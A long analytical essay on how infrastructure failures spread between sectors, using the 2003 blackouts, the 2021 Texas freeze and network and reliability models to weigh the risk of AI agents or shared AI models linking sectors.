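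The paths between sectors may be changing too. TNO's team found hardly any two-way effects, but data centres now use so much electricity that they can disturb the grid that supplies them. In February 2025 a high-voltage line failed in northern Virginia, and about 40 data centres switched to backup power at the same moment, which passed the disturbance back to the grid. Power Magazine reports that the grid lost 1,800 megawatts of demand within seconds, enough to supply more than a million homes. A similar event had happened nearby in July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, treats these events as evidence of a new kind of risk that planners have mostly not prepared for.

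The labels would miss the kind of failure that the argument about AI predicts. If one wrong forecast from an AI agent disrupted both a waterworks and an electricity utility, neither failure would have caused the other, so neither would count as cascade initiating or cascade resulting. A researcher relying on the labels would see two unrelated incidents, each confined to its own sector, and treat both as evidence for the premise.

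## What stopped past failures from spreading

Most of the failures in TNO's British data stayed within the infrastructure where they began. At least five things besides siloed control, the explanation given in Premise 2, can contain a failure in this way, and none of them depends on keeping operators' control systems separate.

### Six possible explanations

Buffers such as batteries, diesel generators, full water towers and cash stop a failure from spreading if engineers restore the lost supply before the reserve runs out. A two-hour power cut may therefore have no effect on the water sector, while a two-day cut at the same substation closes the waterworks.

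Automatic protection can isolate a short circuit from the rest of the network by using a relay to open a breaker within a tenth of a second. A more drastic form is load-shedding, in which relays cut off some customers when generation falls short of demand, so that the others can keep their supply. But disconnecting equipment can also spread a failure. Hines, O'Hara and colleagues explain in *Cascading Failures* that the load a lost component was carrying moves almost instantly to the rest of the network, where it may overload something else.

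Staff can also switch to manual operation. Crews can open valves, start pumps on site or direct traffic at a junction without a working control system, if they have time and still know how.

Distance limits many failures without anyone intervening. A burst water main floods only the streets nearby, and a disturbance in a power grid weakens as it travels. Differences in equipment also help, because a flaw in one manufacturer's controller can't stop a plant that uses another's.

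The remaining possible explanation is separate control. If no channel connects two operators' control systems, a wrong command, faulty program or false reading in one cannot reach the other. Premise 2 holds only if this separation did much to contain past failures. The North American blackout of August 2003 is a good case for checking this, because the American and Canadian governments reconstructed it almost second by second.

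### A frozen alarm program in Ohio

The August 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio and the control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 14:14, the program that raised alarms in that control room stalled while processing a single event. New readings piled up behind it and overflowed their allotted memory. Nothing warned the operators that the program had stalled, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and the system automatically moved its software to a standby server. The alarm program was still frozen after the move, and 13 minutes later the standby failed too. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed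 they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room. The alarms still weren't working, and the technicians learned this only at 15:42, when an operator told them.

The fault spread from one server to the other because FirstEnergy had linked them so that one could take over from the other. It did not spread to the neighbouring utilities, which ran their own control systems and kept receiving accurate readings from FirstEnergy's system. Separate control probably limited the damage here, which is the best support for premise 2 in this case.

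Differences in equipment would have given some of the same protection. FirstEnergy's software was a General Electric product, and a Canadian Electricity Association survey after the blackout found no Canadian company using it. Canadian utilities therefore had two defences against this flaw, and it's impossible to tell from the blackout which one mattered.

### Neighbours who could not see the problem

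Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms and did not notice.

Other organisations had some of the relevant information. American Electric Power (AEP), whose grid adjoins FirstEnergy's, saw one of the shared lines disconnect and reconnect at 14:27 and called FirstEnergy to ask about it. The FirstEnergy operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report.

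The regional coordinator, MISO, monitored the grid across several utilities. It used a state estimator, a program that combines readings with a model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows everywhere. Soon after midday the estimator failed because its model showed a line in Indiana as in service when it was out. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic runs, corrected the model, and went to lunch without switching the runs back on. At 14:02 another line failed, in the territory of Dayton Power and Light, which was overseen by a different coordinator, PJM. No automatic link carried that line's status to MISO, and MISO's operators believed the line was still working until they telephoned PJM at about 15:29. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

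According to the Task Force, the loss of the Dayton line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because the missing information kept MISO's estimator from working, so separation made things worse at this step.

Better links would not have been enough. MISO received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers but missed them because its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. Neighbours lacked information about the state of the grid, which they could have had without any power to switch FirstEnergy's equipment. The case therefore supports sharing readings across operators more than sharing control.

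A single control room for the whole region might have acted in time. The Task Force estimates that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the next major line failed might have prevented the blackout. But if the alarm program had frozen in a shared control room, operators would have lost their alarms for the whole region, and no neighbour with a working system could have telephoned them.

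### Seven minutes of cascade

At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the line between Sammis and Star, two substations in Ohio, although there was no short circuit. The line was badly overloaded and its voltage had dropped, and a relay of that type cannot distinguish this combination from a distant fault. Power that had been flowing through Ohio took other routes, through Michigan and later through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, where relays disconnected more lines for similar reasons. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

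Separate control made no difference at this stage. The disturbance reached New York through the power lines, not through a program or command from FirstEnergy, and it moved too fast for anyone to respond. The Task Force writes that human intervention cannot stop such a cascade once it has begun.

Several other factors did stop it:

- The swings in voltage and current weakened with distance until they no longer set off relays.
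- Dense networks of very high-voltage lines, such as AEP's and PJM's, absorbed swings that sparser networks could not.
- Relays cut the lines between the failing north-east and the rest of the grid. The far north-west of Ontario lost its connection to the rest of the province and kept its power, because it was still joined to Manitoba and Minnesota.
- Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces broke away with enough generation to meet their own demand, helped by load-shedding.
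- Québec's links to its neighbours use direct current, which does not transmit swings in frequency, and the province suffered only small effects.

All five fall under distance, automatic protection or differences in equipment. Reserves of voltage support also helped. Operators in PJM, New York and New England had expected heavy demand and kept extra support ready, while many generators in the Midwest had none to spare.

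Protection systems did the most to contain the blackout, but they were unreliable and also did some of the damage. Relays spread the cascade by disconnecting lines that had no fault, and many generators shut down before load-shedding could restore the balance. New York's relays shed more than 10,600 megawatts of demand, but much of the state lost power anyway. Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, in *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (2008), describe the related problem of hidden failures, which are relay defects that go unnoticed until a fault elsewhere makes the relay disconnect equipment unnecessarily.

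### Water, roads and telephones

The Task Force's security team did not examine the outage's effects on other sectors. Canada's public safety department (PSEPC) analyzed them separately in *Ontario-U.S. Power Outage* (2006), and trade magazines reported on the effects in several American cities.

Cleveland had four main pumping stations and needed only one to supply all its customers. All four lost power together, which officials had never anticipated. According to WaterWorld's *Power outage leads to loss of water service in some areas*, the mayor estimated that close to a million people lost water, and after the pumps restarted, the city still had to flush 5,000 miles of pipe. The three spare stations were good protection against a broken pump, but not against a loss of power, which all four needed.

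ENR's *When the northeast power grid trips interlinked networks stumble as well* reports that Detroit lost all five of its water treatment plants in the 2003 blackout. Three were working again within three hours. Three sewage plants in north-east Ohio stopped for up to 15 hours, and one of them discharged about four million gallons of raw sewage into Lake Erie. *Blackout 2003*, a study of four inner-city hospitals, reports that the ban on using public drinking water in Detroit and Cleveland lasted four days.

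Separate control made no difference here, because a pump without electricity stops no matter who controls it. Backup generators would have helped, and Detroit's water department responded by re-examining its requirements for them.

Traffic signals went dark, and staff had to check them one by one when power returned. In Michigan, rolling blackouts forced crews to retime some signals more than once. A review quoted by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) found that the transport agencies that kept their advanced traffic systems running had bought independent power sources beforehand. Most landlines also kept working because the exchanges had batteries and generators, but many mobile masts failed once their backup power ran out.

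### What siloed control does and does not block

Keeping operators' control systems separate can stop wrong commands, faulty software and bad data from spreading, because they need a channel into another operator's system. It cannot stop the loss of a service from affecting other sectors. FirstEnergy's frozen program did not spread beyond the company, but the blackout that followed affected waterworks in two states.

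Keeping control systems separate also doesn't stop a command's physical effects from spreading. On 4 November 2006, German grid operators disconnected two lines over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The command went only to those lines, but within half an hour 15 million people in several European countries had lost power, according to Hines and colleagues.

The damage to water, roads and telephones in 2003 came through service dependency, so it is little evidence of what would happen if one AI agent controlled both the power grid and the water pumps. The spread of those failures between sectors does not show that siloed control is worthless. When a power cut did not disrupt the waterworks, siloed control should not get the credit either, because something else must have stopped the failure, most likely a generator, a full tank or a quick repair.

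Separation between companies is also weaker than it looks if they share software and can be reached from the same outside network. In January 2003 an internet worm called Slammer took down monitoring computers at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy nuclear plant that was idle at the time. The North American Electric Reliability Council later concluded that the worm had also blocked commands at other utilities, though it caused no outages. The worm could reach vulnerable computers at each utility from outside, so it did not have to travel from one utility's control room to the next.

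Investigators found no evidence that worms played a part in the August blackout. This finding is less certain than the electrical timeline because the security team relied on interviews, telephone transcripts, intelligence and a modelling study, and decided it did not need to examine the logs of routers, firewalls and control systems. The team had enough evidence to rule out an attack as a likely cause, but less evidence about whether smaller software faults had spread unnoticed between companies.

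### The case for siloed control as an untested protection

A defender of premise 2 can reply that few control errors spread between sectors because they had no channel to spread through. On this view, siloed control has been protecting infrastructure, and people will notice its value only once it is gone. Baldick and colleagues make a similar point about power grids, where the links that carry a failure often go unnoticed until some event exposes them.

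The historical record can't settle how often control errors cross into another sector when a channel exists. Suppose, for illustration, that operators make 1,000 serious control errors a year, and that one in 10,000 of these happens in a system with a channel into another sector. That is one such error every ten years. If half of these errors crossed, there would be a crossing about every 20 years; if one in a hundred crossed, about every 1,000 years. Ten years of records would probably contain no crossings in either case, but the first case would be far more dangerous if AI agents opened channels everywhere.

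The reply is right that a clean record doesn't prove siloed control unnecessary. But the record doesn't prove siloed control valuable either, because it would be just as clean if local checks would have caught nearly every error. Premise 2 still doesn't hold as an account of the past, since many past failures were losses of service. It is plausible only as the narrower claim that siloed control kept control errors from crossing between sectors.

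Testing the narrower form requires counting the errors that had a path to another sector and how many of them spread. Combined water and electricity companies, in principle the best test of premise 2, could supply both counts if their records include the errors that staff caught in time. However, there may be too few such companies to give a reliable rate.

Electricity utilities offer a larger sample. Their control centres already exchange some readings every two to four seconds, and researchers could count how often a wrong reading from one utility led another to take a wrong action. The rate would probably be lower between sectors, because electricity utilities use each other's readings for the same purpose, while a waterworks would have less reason to act on them. The count would also cover only bad data, not the wrong commands that an agent with permission to operate equipment in both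 sectors could pass on directly.

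## How links between networks change the size of failures

An AI agent that works in two sectors adds a link between them. Depending on the mathematical model, an added link can make failures larger, add almost nothing to a cascade, or even make large failures rarer.

### A two-sector branching model

Suppose each energy failure causes an average of *a* failures in telecommunications, and each telecommunications failure causes an average of *b* failures in energy. Both numbers can be fractions. If *a* is 0.3, ten energy failures cause an average of three telecommunications failures.

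A single energy failure then causes a telecommunications failures, which cause ab further energy failures, which cause a × ab further telecommunications failures, and so on. The sum of this series is

expected total = (1 + a) / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. The product ab is the number of new energy failures that come back after one round trip. If it is below 1, each round is smaller on average than the one before, and the cascade dies out. If it is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until there is little left to fail.

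The values of a and b in this table are invented.

| a (energy to telecommunications) | b (telecommunications to energy) | Expected total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.00 |

Even a strong one-way link less than doubles the total, because the cascade stops after its first step. A weak return link adds little to this, but strong links in both directions add a great deal. A small change in a link also matters much more near the bottom of the table than near the top. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.04 failures when a is 0.3, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than three when a is 0.9. The harm from a new link so depends heavily on the links that already exist. TNO's news reports hardly ever described two-way effects, which suggests that most pairs of sectors are near the top of the table.

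The model assumes that a and b stay the same during a cascade. In Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, the characteristic feature of cascading failure is that each failure weakens the system and makes the next more likely. Both numbers would then rise during a cascade, and a pair of sectors that starts out safe might not stay safe. Averages also hide how failures cluster. A value of 0.3 could mean that one power cut in ten disables three telephone exchanges and the other nine disable none.

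### Gas and electricity in Texas

The gas and electricity networks in Texas were strongly linked in both directions when severe cold hit the state in February 2021. Much of the state's electricity comes from gas-fired power stations, and parts of its gas industry run on electricity. Gas wells and processing equipment froze, and some power stations ran short of fuel. Other power stations froze. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Some of those cuts hit gas facilities, which further reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Millions of people lost electricity, some of them for days.

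The case shows that a return path can exist and do harm, but it doesn't give a value for a or b. The cold damaged both sectors directly, and federal investigators later attributed more of the lost gas production to freezing than to power cuts. Multiplying the failures in one sector by an assumed rate of spread would wrongly attribute weather damage to the link.

The return path also depended partly on how utilities decided whose power to cut. They had lists of customers to protect during emergency cuts, but many gas facilities were missing because their owners had not registered them as critical. Better lists would have reduced b without any change to the pipes or power lines.

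### Two networks that need each other everywhere

The best-known model of linked networks, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), is much more alarming than the branching example. It pairs each station in a power network with one computer in a communication network. The station needs the computer to control it, and the computer needs the station for electricity. A station or computer (a node) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest group of nodes in its own network that can reach one another.

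The cascade alternates between the two networks:

1. Some power stations, chosen at random, fail.
2. The computers that depended on them lose power.
3. Other power stations, now cut off from the main body of the grid, fail as well, and so do their computers.
4. The loss of these computers splits the communication network. Computers outside its main body fail, and their power stations fail with them.
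5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more nodes drop out.

The mathematics is simplest for random networks, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the first step, and μ the fraction still working at the end. For a single network, μ solves

μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))

and for two networks with the same k, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

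μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))²

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the main body. It appears twice because a node in the coupled system needs such a link in both networks.

The square also explains why the collapse is sudden. When μ is very small, the bracket is roughly kμ. For a single network, the right-hand side is then roughly pkμ, so a small working part can survive as long as pk is above 1. As p falls, the network shrinks smoothly and disappears at p = 1/k. For two networks, the right-hand side is roughly pk²μ², which is smaller than μ when μ is close to zero. A very small working part therefore can't survive, so the system either keeps a sizeable working part or loses everything. It collapses at p = 2.4554/k, when a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes is still working.

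With an average of four links per node, a single network falls apart only after 75% of its nodes have failed at random, while a pair of coupled networks falls apart after 39%. Just before the pair falls apart, about 31% of the nodes in each network still work, and just after, almost none do.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures well, but in the coupled model hubs make the networks more vulnerable to them, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

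Close to the threshold, the number of working nodes falls very slowly over many rounds before it plunges. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest that a well-timed intervention during the slow stage could stop the cascade with few resources. Staff would have to recognise this stage, though, and they could easily mistake a nearly constant count of working nodes for stability.

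These results assume that every node depends on a node in the other network. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, review a version in which only some nodes do, for example because the other computers have emergency power. When 80% of nodes depended on the other network, the collapse was still abrupt, but at 10% the system declined smoothly, much like a single network. If enough sites have batteries or generators, they can therefore prevent a sudden collapse as well as delay individual failures, at least for as long as the batteries and fuel last.

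### Did Italy's 2003 blackout follow the model?

Network scientists often illustrate the model with the blackout that left almost all of Italy without electricity on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute the blackout to the coupling between the power and communication networks. Valdez and colleagues write that failures in the communication and transport networks in turn sped up the failure of the grid.

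The map that usually accompanies this account shows a simulation of what would have happened if Italy's infrastructure had followed a model's rules. The modellers placed the country's power stations and control servers at their real locations, linked each server to the nearest station, and removed one station. Four servers lost power, three more lost their connection to the main network, and the failure then passed back and forth between the power and control networks until more than half the system was down.

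UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, gave a different account in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). It found that a heavily loaded Swiss power line sagged and discharged into a tree at 03:01. Attempts to reconnect the line failed because the electrical angle between its two ends was too large. Power moved to a second Swiss line, which carried about 110% of its rated load and could do so safely for only about 15 minutes.

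The Swiss control centre telephoned its Italian counterpart at 03:11 and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy made the cut ten minutes later, but it wasn't enough. At 03:25 the second line also discharged into a tree. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later, and the isolated Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

UCTE gives four main reasons: the failed reconnection, the operators' lack of urgency about the overload, electrical instability in Italy, and the way the line owners cut trees. It does not list a breakdown of the communication network. The Swiss operator communicated poorly, making only one call and not following an agreed procedure for warning France by fax, but its equipment still worked.

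*Electric System vulnerabilities* (Stefanini, 2005), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the findings of Italy's energy regulator on telecommunications problems during the restoration. From 08:00 to 14:40, engineers could not use the automatic system for controlling the grid remotely, because the telecommunications equipment it relied on had lost power and its emergency supply was inadequate. They used a satellite system and switched equipment by hand instead, which slowed the work.

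Electricity and telecommunications therefore depended on each other in Italy, but the telecommunications failures prolonged the blackout and did not cause it. The model describes how many nodes fail but not how long repairs take, so it leaves out the part of the event where mutual dependence did the most harm.

Valdez and colleagues say such models are simplified and show possible mechanisms, while engineers' models make predictions for particular systems. The weakest assumption for a power grid is that a station stops the moment its computer does. In Ohio in August 2003, for example, FirstEnergy's power lines kept working after the company's alarm program failed.

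### Models in which links help

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, the communication network can fail and take power stations with it, but it never helps anyone to run them. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) added this benefit in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They attached a communication network to a varying share of the 2,383 nodes in a model of the Polish power grid. Where a node had this link and an open path to the control centre, the centre could measure overloads and adjust supply or demand before more lines failed.

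They then disabled 5% of the nodes at random and compared three designs. In the first, communication equipment had reliable batteries and survived power cuts. In the second, the equipment was more likely to fail the more local demand was cut off. In both of these designs, more links made the grid more robust. In the third, generators and customers went offline as soon as their communication node failed, and more links made the grid weaker. Korkali and colleagues consider the third design unrealistic because it departs substantially from industry standards.

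More realistic physics can also make links look more dangerous. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014) added power line overloads to an abstract model of mutual dependence and found that no large working part survived, whatever the size of the initial failure. The models differ mainly in what links can do. Adding links does harm if they can only transmit failures, but the benefit can outweigh the risk if they also let someone relieve an overload.

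Links can help even without a control centre, because they let excess load move to another network. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht used a "sandpile" model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). In this model, grains of sand represent load and fall on nodes at random. A node that holds too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node with three neighbours in its own network, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network.

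The chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network fell by about 70% as the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, then rose again as more links were added. When there are few links between the networks, the second network mostly absorbs the load it receives, but with too many, it sends load back and passes on cascades of its own. Each new link also increases the amount of load the system can hold, so the largest cascades have more load to spread.

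The best number of links depends on whether failures are counted in one network or across both. As links increased, each network had fewer large cascades, but the largest cascades across both networks grew. Small cascades also became more common. When the networks had different capacities, the one with less capacity did best with about 5% of its nodes linked, and the one with more did best with about 30%. Two operators could therefore disagree about how many nodes to link, and a number that suited both might still be bad for the public.

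Every link in the branching example adds failures to those that would have happened anyway, whereas a link between similar networks in the sandpile only changes where topplings happen, because each toppling causes one more on average however many links there are. Brummitt and colleagues had neighbouring power grids in mind, which can take each other's load, but a telephone network can't absorb surplus electricity. A waterworks can relieve a strained grid by postponing some of its pumping, so the result may apply to electricity and water to a limited extent. However, the sandpile ignores the physical laws of power flow, and its figure of 7.5% is no guide to a real system.

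### Power and water in a simulated Phoenix

*Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures*, a paper listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a more detailed simulation. It uses realistic but invented power and water networks for Phoenix, Arizona, and calculates flows with standard engineering software. In 89% of 120,000 runs, the initial failure of transmission lines caused no outage at a substation or in the water system. About 3.69% of runs produced "large cascading failures across both power and water systems", according to the summary.

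*A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans* (Hoff, 2023), an earlier account of the work, explains the method and makes the second figure look less dramatic. Each run began with the random failure of one to four transmission lines. The software rerouted the power, disconnected any line whose load exceeded a set limit, and repeated this until no line was overloaded. If a substation lost power, the water pumps in its area stopped, and a second program recalculated the pressure at 47,115 points in the water network.

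In 4,427 runs, or 3.69% of the total, a failure reached the water system by cutting power to at least one pump. Serious failures of both systems were much rarer. Hoff's tables show that in more than half of the 4,427 runs, no more than 24 points lost adequate water pressure. In about 1,000 runs, under 1% of the total, roughly 4,400 points lost adequate pressure, or 9% of the network.

The water shortages often extended well beyond the areas that lost power. In one pattern, which occurred in 623 runs, 4,353 points lost adequate water pressure, and all but 272 of them still had electricity. When several neighbouring pumps stopped, the remaining pumps could not maintain pressure in districts that still had power.

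The simulation's percentages do not predict how often Phoenix will have such failures, because every run began with a failure, a quarter of the runs began with four at once, and real lines do not fail at random. The simulation also left out Phoenix's water tanks and backup generators, so it probably overstates how easily a short power cut would affect the water supply. However, failures could pass only from power to water (b was zero in the branching model), so the simulation could not produce the kind of feedback that occurred in Texas.

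### Links that interpret and choose

None of these models includes an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is the control centre in Korkali and colleagues' model, which reads measurements from the grid and decides what to change. But it always chooses the best action for the information it has. An AI agent might misread a correct measurement, act sensibly on a false one, or do nothing.

It is hard to assign the agent a fixed a or b because its response to a failure can vary. A pump without electricity always stops, but an agent that learns of a power cut might delay some pumping in one case and empty a tank in another, depending on its instructions and what else it has read. It might also behave differently in a rare emergency than on ordinary days, when operators would collect most of their data about it.

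The models also use a set of links chosen before the first failure. An agent with broad permissions could use a connection that nobody had included in the model, such as an ordering system or a shared calendar. The links would then change during the cascade.

Most of the models treat a node as either working or failed, so they miss errors that control coupling can transmit. A pump that runs at the wrong time on an agent's instructions would still count as working. Hoff writes that researchers mostly study physical and geographic links, while cyber and logical links, which are closest to an agent's decisions, remain difficult to capture.

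Even in a model that captured all this, an agent's effect might differ between pairs of sectors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent prevents a third of the failures that would pass from energy to telecommunications but triples the number that pass back. If a and b were 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.2 and 0.3, and the expected total falls from 1.34 to 1.28. If they were 0.9 and 0.3, they become 0.6 and 0.9, and the total rises from 2.60 to 3.48. The agent makes the first pair of sectors safer but the second more dangerous, so testing it in one city would not show that it was safe in another.

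## Common-mode failure and propagated failure

In most network models, failure spreads from one sector to another. But two unconnected sectors can also fail together if both rely on the same faulty component. A shared AI model makes this possible even where no agent has access to more than one sector.

### Definitions

A propagated failure is a failure in one system that causes a failure in another, and a chain of these is a cascade. A common-mode failure is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, with none of them causing another to fail. This definition follows the international technical report ISO/TR 12489, which requires that the failures result from a single event and are "not consequences of each other" (quoted in Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*).

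Reliability engineers usually call this a common cause failure. Some reserve "common mode" for cases where the items also fail in the same way, such as ten valves that all stick open. That narrower sense is of little use across sectors, because a bank and a waterworks that rely on the same faulty model will rarely fail in the same way.

Zio (2025) gives an example of each type in a lecture on dependent failures. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant was a common cause failure, because it burned cables that served several safety systems. The 2003 North American blackout was a cascade.

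In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items did. If sand in a pipe wears out two valves, the sand is the root cause and the valves' position in the same pipe is the coupling factor. If two operators share an AI model, the root cause might be a gap in the training data, and the coupling factor would be that they both use the model. Rausand's list of typical coupling factors includes "same software".

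Failures with a common cause can happen at different times. In Rausand's example, damp air in a production room damages all the gas detectors there, but they may fail a long time apart. Similarly, a flaw in a shared model could mislead a water company during a summer drought and an electricity utility during a January frost. The utility would then have months to prevent the second failure, if anyone recognised the cause of the first.

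Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure from propagation in their October 2026 paper, and note that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. If electricity and water fail on the same afternoon, the failures are correlated whether a power cut stopped the pumps or both operators relied on the same faulty model. To show a cascade, an investigator has to find what passed from one system to the other.

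Many authors use the words more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, says that faults in a widely used model can "propagate" across all the applications that depend on it, even if those applications don't affect one another.

### Why the defences differ

According to the review *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, defences against common cause failures remove the coupling that lets one cause affect several components, while defences against cascades interrupt the path along which a failure spreads.

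Diversity is the main defence against common-mode failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines diversity as different means of performing a required function. A water company could forecast demand with a different model from the one the electricity utility uses, or check the forecast against a simple formula. Barriers and buffers, such as circuit breakers and full water tanks, protect against propagated failure.

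Defences against one type of failure do little against the other. A firewall between two utilities doesn't help if both have bought the same faulty model, because nothing has to cross the firewall for both to fail. Similarly, switching to a different forecasting model doesn't keep a pump running when it has no electricity.

Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, study a system of two components that can fail together from a shared cause or one after the other. They assume that 10% of each component's failures are shared, and that a failure of the first has a 10% chance of causing the second to fail. Suppose an electricity utility and a waterworks each have a 1% yearly chance of failing from their own or shared causes, a figure invented for illustration. The paper's percentages would then give a 0.1% yearly chance of a shared failure and a 0.09% chance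 (10% of the remaining 0.9%) of a failure that spreads from electricity to water. Perfect diversity would prevent only the shared failures and a perfect buffer only the spreading ones, so either alone would leave about half the risk of losing both services.

### Four ways a shared model can cause trouble

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on UK financial firms, lists events that would simultaneously affect every firm that relies on a widely used model: a correlated failure, a systematic bias, an availability incident or an exploited vulnerability. When several infrastructure sectors use one model, it helps to distinguish four cases, the last of which the paper does not list.

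If a hosted model goes offline, an electricity utility's fault-sorting assistant and a bank's fraud checks that both rely on it might stop in the same minute. For the utility and the bank, this is a common-mode failure, since neither caused the other's outage. But it is also a propagated failure, because it spread from the AI supplier to each customer through an ordinary service dependency.

Hauge and colleagues found the same ambiguity on an oil and gas installation where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a typical common cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues concluded that analysts should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. An AI supplier is similar to the hydraulic unit, so both types of defence can work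 against an outage. An operator can arrange a second supplier, or keep a manual procedure for staff to use until the service returns.

A model can also make the same mistake for every operator that uses it while the service runs normally. Suppose an electricity utility, a water company and a railway all use one model to sort maintenance reports, and it wrongly rates a swollen backup battery as a minor fault. All three leave bad batteries in place and discover the problem only when they need backup power. This failure is purely common-mode, because no operator's decision affects another's equipment. It may be harder to notice than an outage, since nothing has visibly stopped.

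The third case is a change that reaches every user, through either a faulty update or an attack on the supplier. A new version of a model might write decimal commas instead of decimal points, causing software at a port and a gas company to misread quantities by a factor of a thousand. Thapa and colleagues point out that the shared part can also be a software library, a collection of documents that the model searches, or an update channel, so operators that have chosen different models may still be exposed to the same failure.

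Such a change is common-mode as long as every operator receives it from the supplier. It becomes propagation if an intruder uses access gained at one operator to break into another. Sharing a model can widen the effects of both accidents and attacks, but it can also make attacks more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a shared provider becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it, and that beyond some number of institutions a rational attacker will concentrate on the provider.

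In the fourth case, many copies of a model respond to the same signal in the same way and create a shock. For example, the price of electricity might drop at two in the morning, and agents at waterworks, cold stores and bus depots might all start pumps, freezers and chargers within a second. Each decision is sensible and saves money, but together they raise demand faster than power stations can respond, and relays disconnect a district.

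This case begins as a shared reaction, since no operator had failed before the relays acted, and it may involve no error. It becomes propagation when the power cut affects a hospital that has no such agent. Diversity would help at the start if the agents chose different times, and barriers such as limits on sudden changes in demand would help later. Tests of a single agent would not reveal the problem. The problem can also occur without AI, as in 2025, when about 40 data centres in northern Virginia disturbed the grid by switching to backup power together.

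### The beta-factor method

Engineers often install two or three copies of a safety device so that one can fail without causing harm. The copies help much less if one cause can disable them all. The beta-factor method, which the engineer Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, takes account of this with a single number. It divides the failure rate λ of each device into two parts:

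λ = λ(own) + λ(shared)

β = λ(shared) / λ

The first part covers failures that affect only that device, and the second covers failures that affect the whole group. Beta is the fraction of a device's failures that are shared. If beta is 10% and one device fails, there is a 10% chance that all the others fail with it.

Engineers can estimate beta from expert judgement, a checklist or failure records. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508 with about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves and similar devices that carry out a safety action, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that connect them. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) also gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, with higher values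 where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

Failure records suggest that engineers have tended to choose beta values that are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff there. They arrived at betas between 11% and 20% for seven groups of safety equipment, whereas a 2013 industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. Within a given equipment group, some installations had no shared failures and others had very many.

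### An example with five sectors

In an invented example, five sectors each have a 1% chance per year of a serious control error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five have one in the same year is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

Now let beta be 10%, because all five sectors use the same model. Each sector still has a 1% chance of an error, made up of 0.9% for errors of its own and 0.1% for errors that affect every sector. Writing p for the yearly chance in each sector, the chance that all five fail is approximately

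βp + ((1 − β)p)⁵

The first term is one in a thousand, and the second is negligible. Sharing a tenth of the errors therefore makes a joint failure ten million times more likely than if all errors were independent. This comparison understates the risk of a shared model, because five independent errors could occur months apart, while a shared error may affect every sector on the same day.

A better model might cut each sector's error rate tenfold, to 0.1%.

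| Yearly chance of an error in each sector | Chance that all five fail, errors independent | Chance that all five fail, beta 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million billion | 1 in 10,000 |

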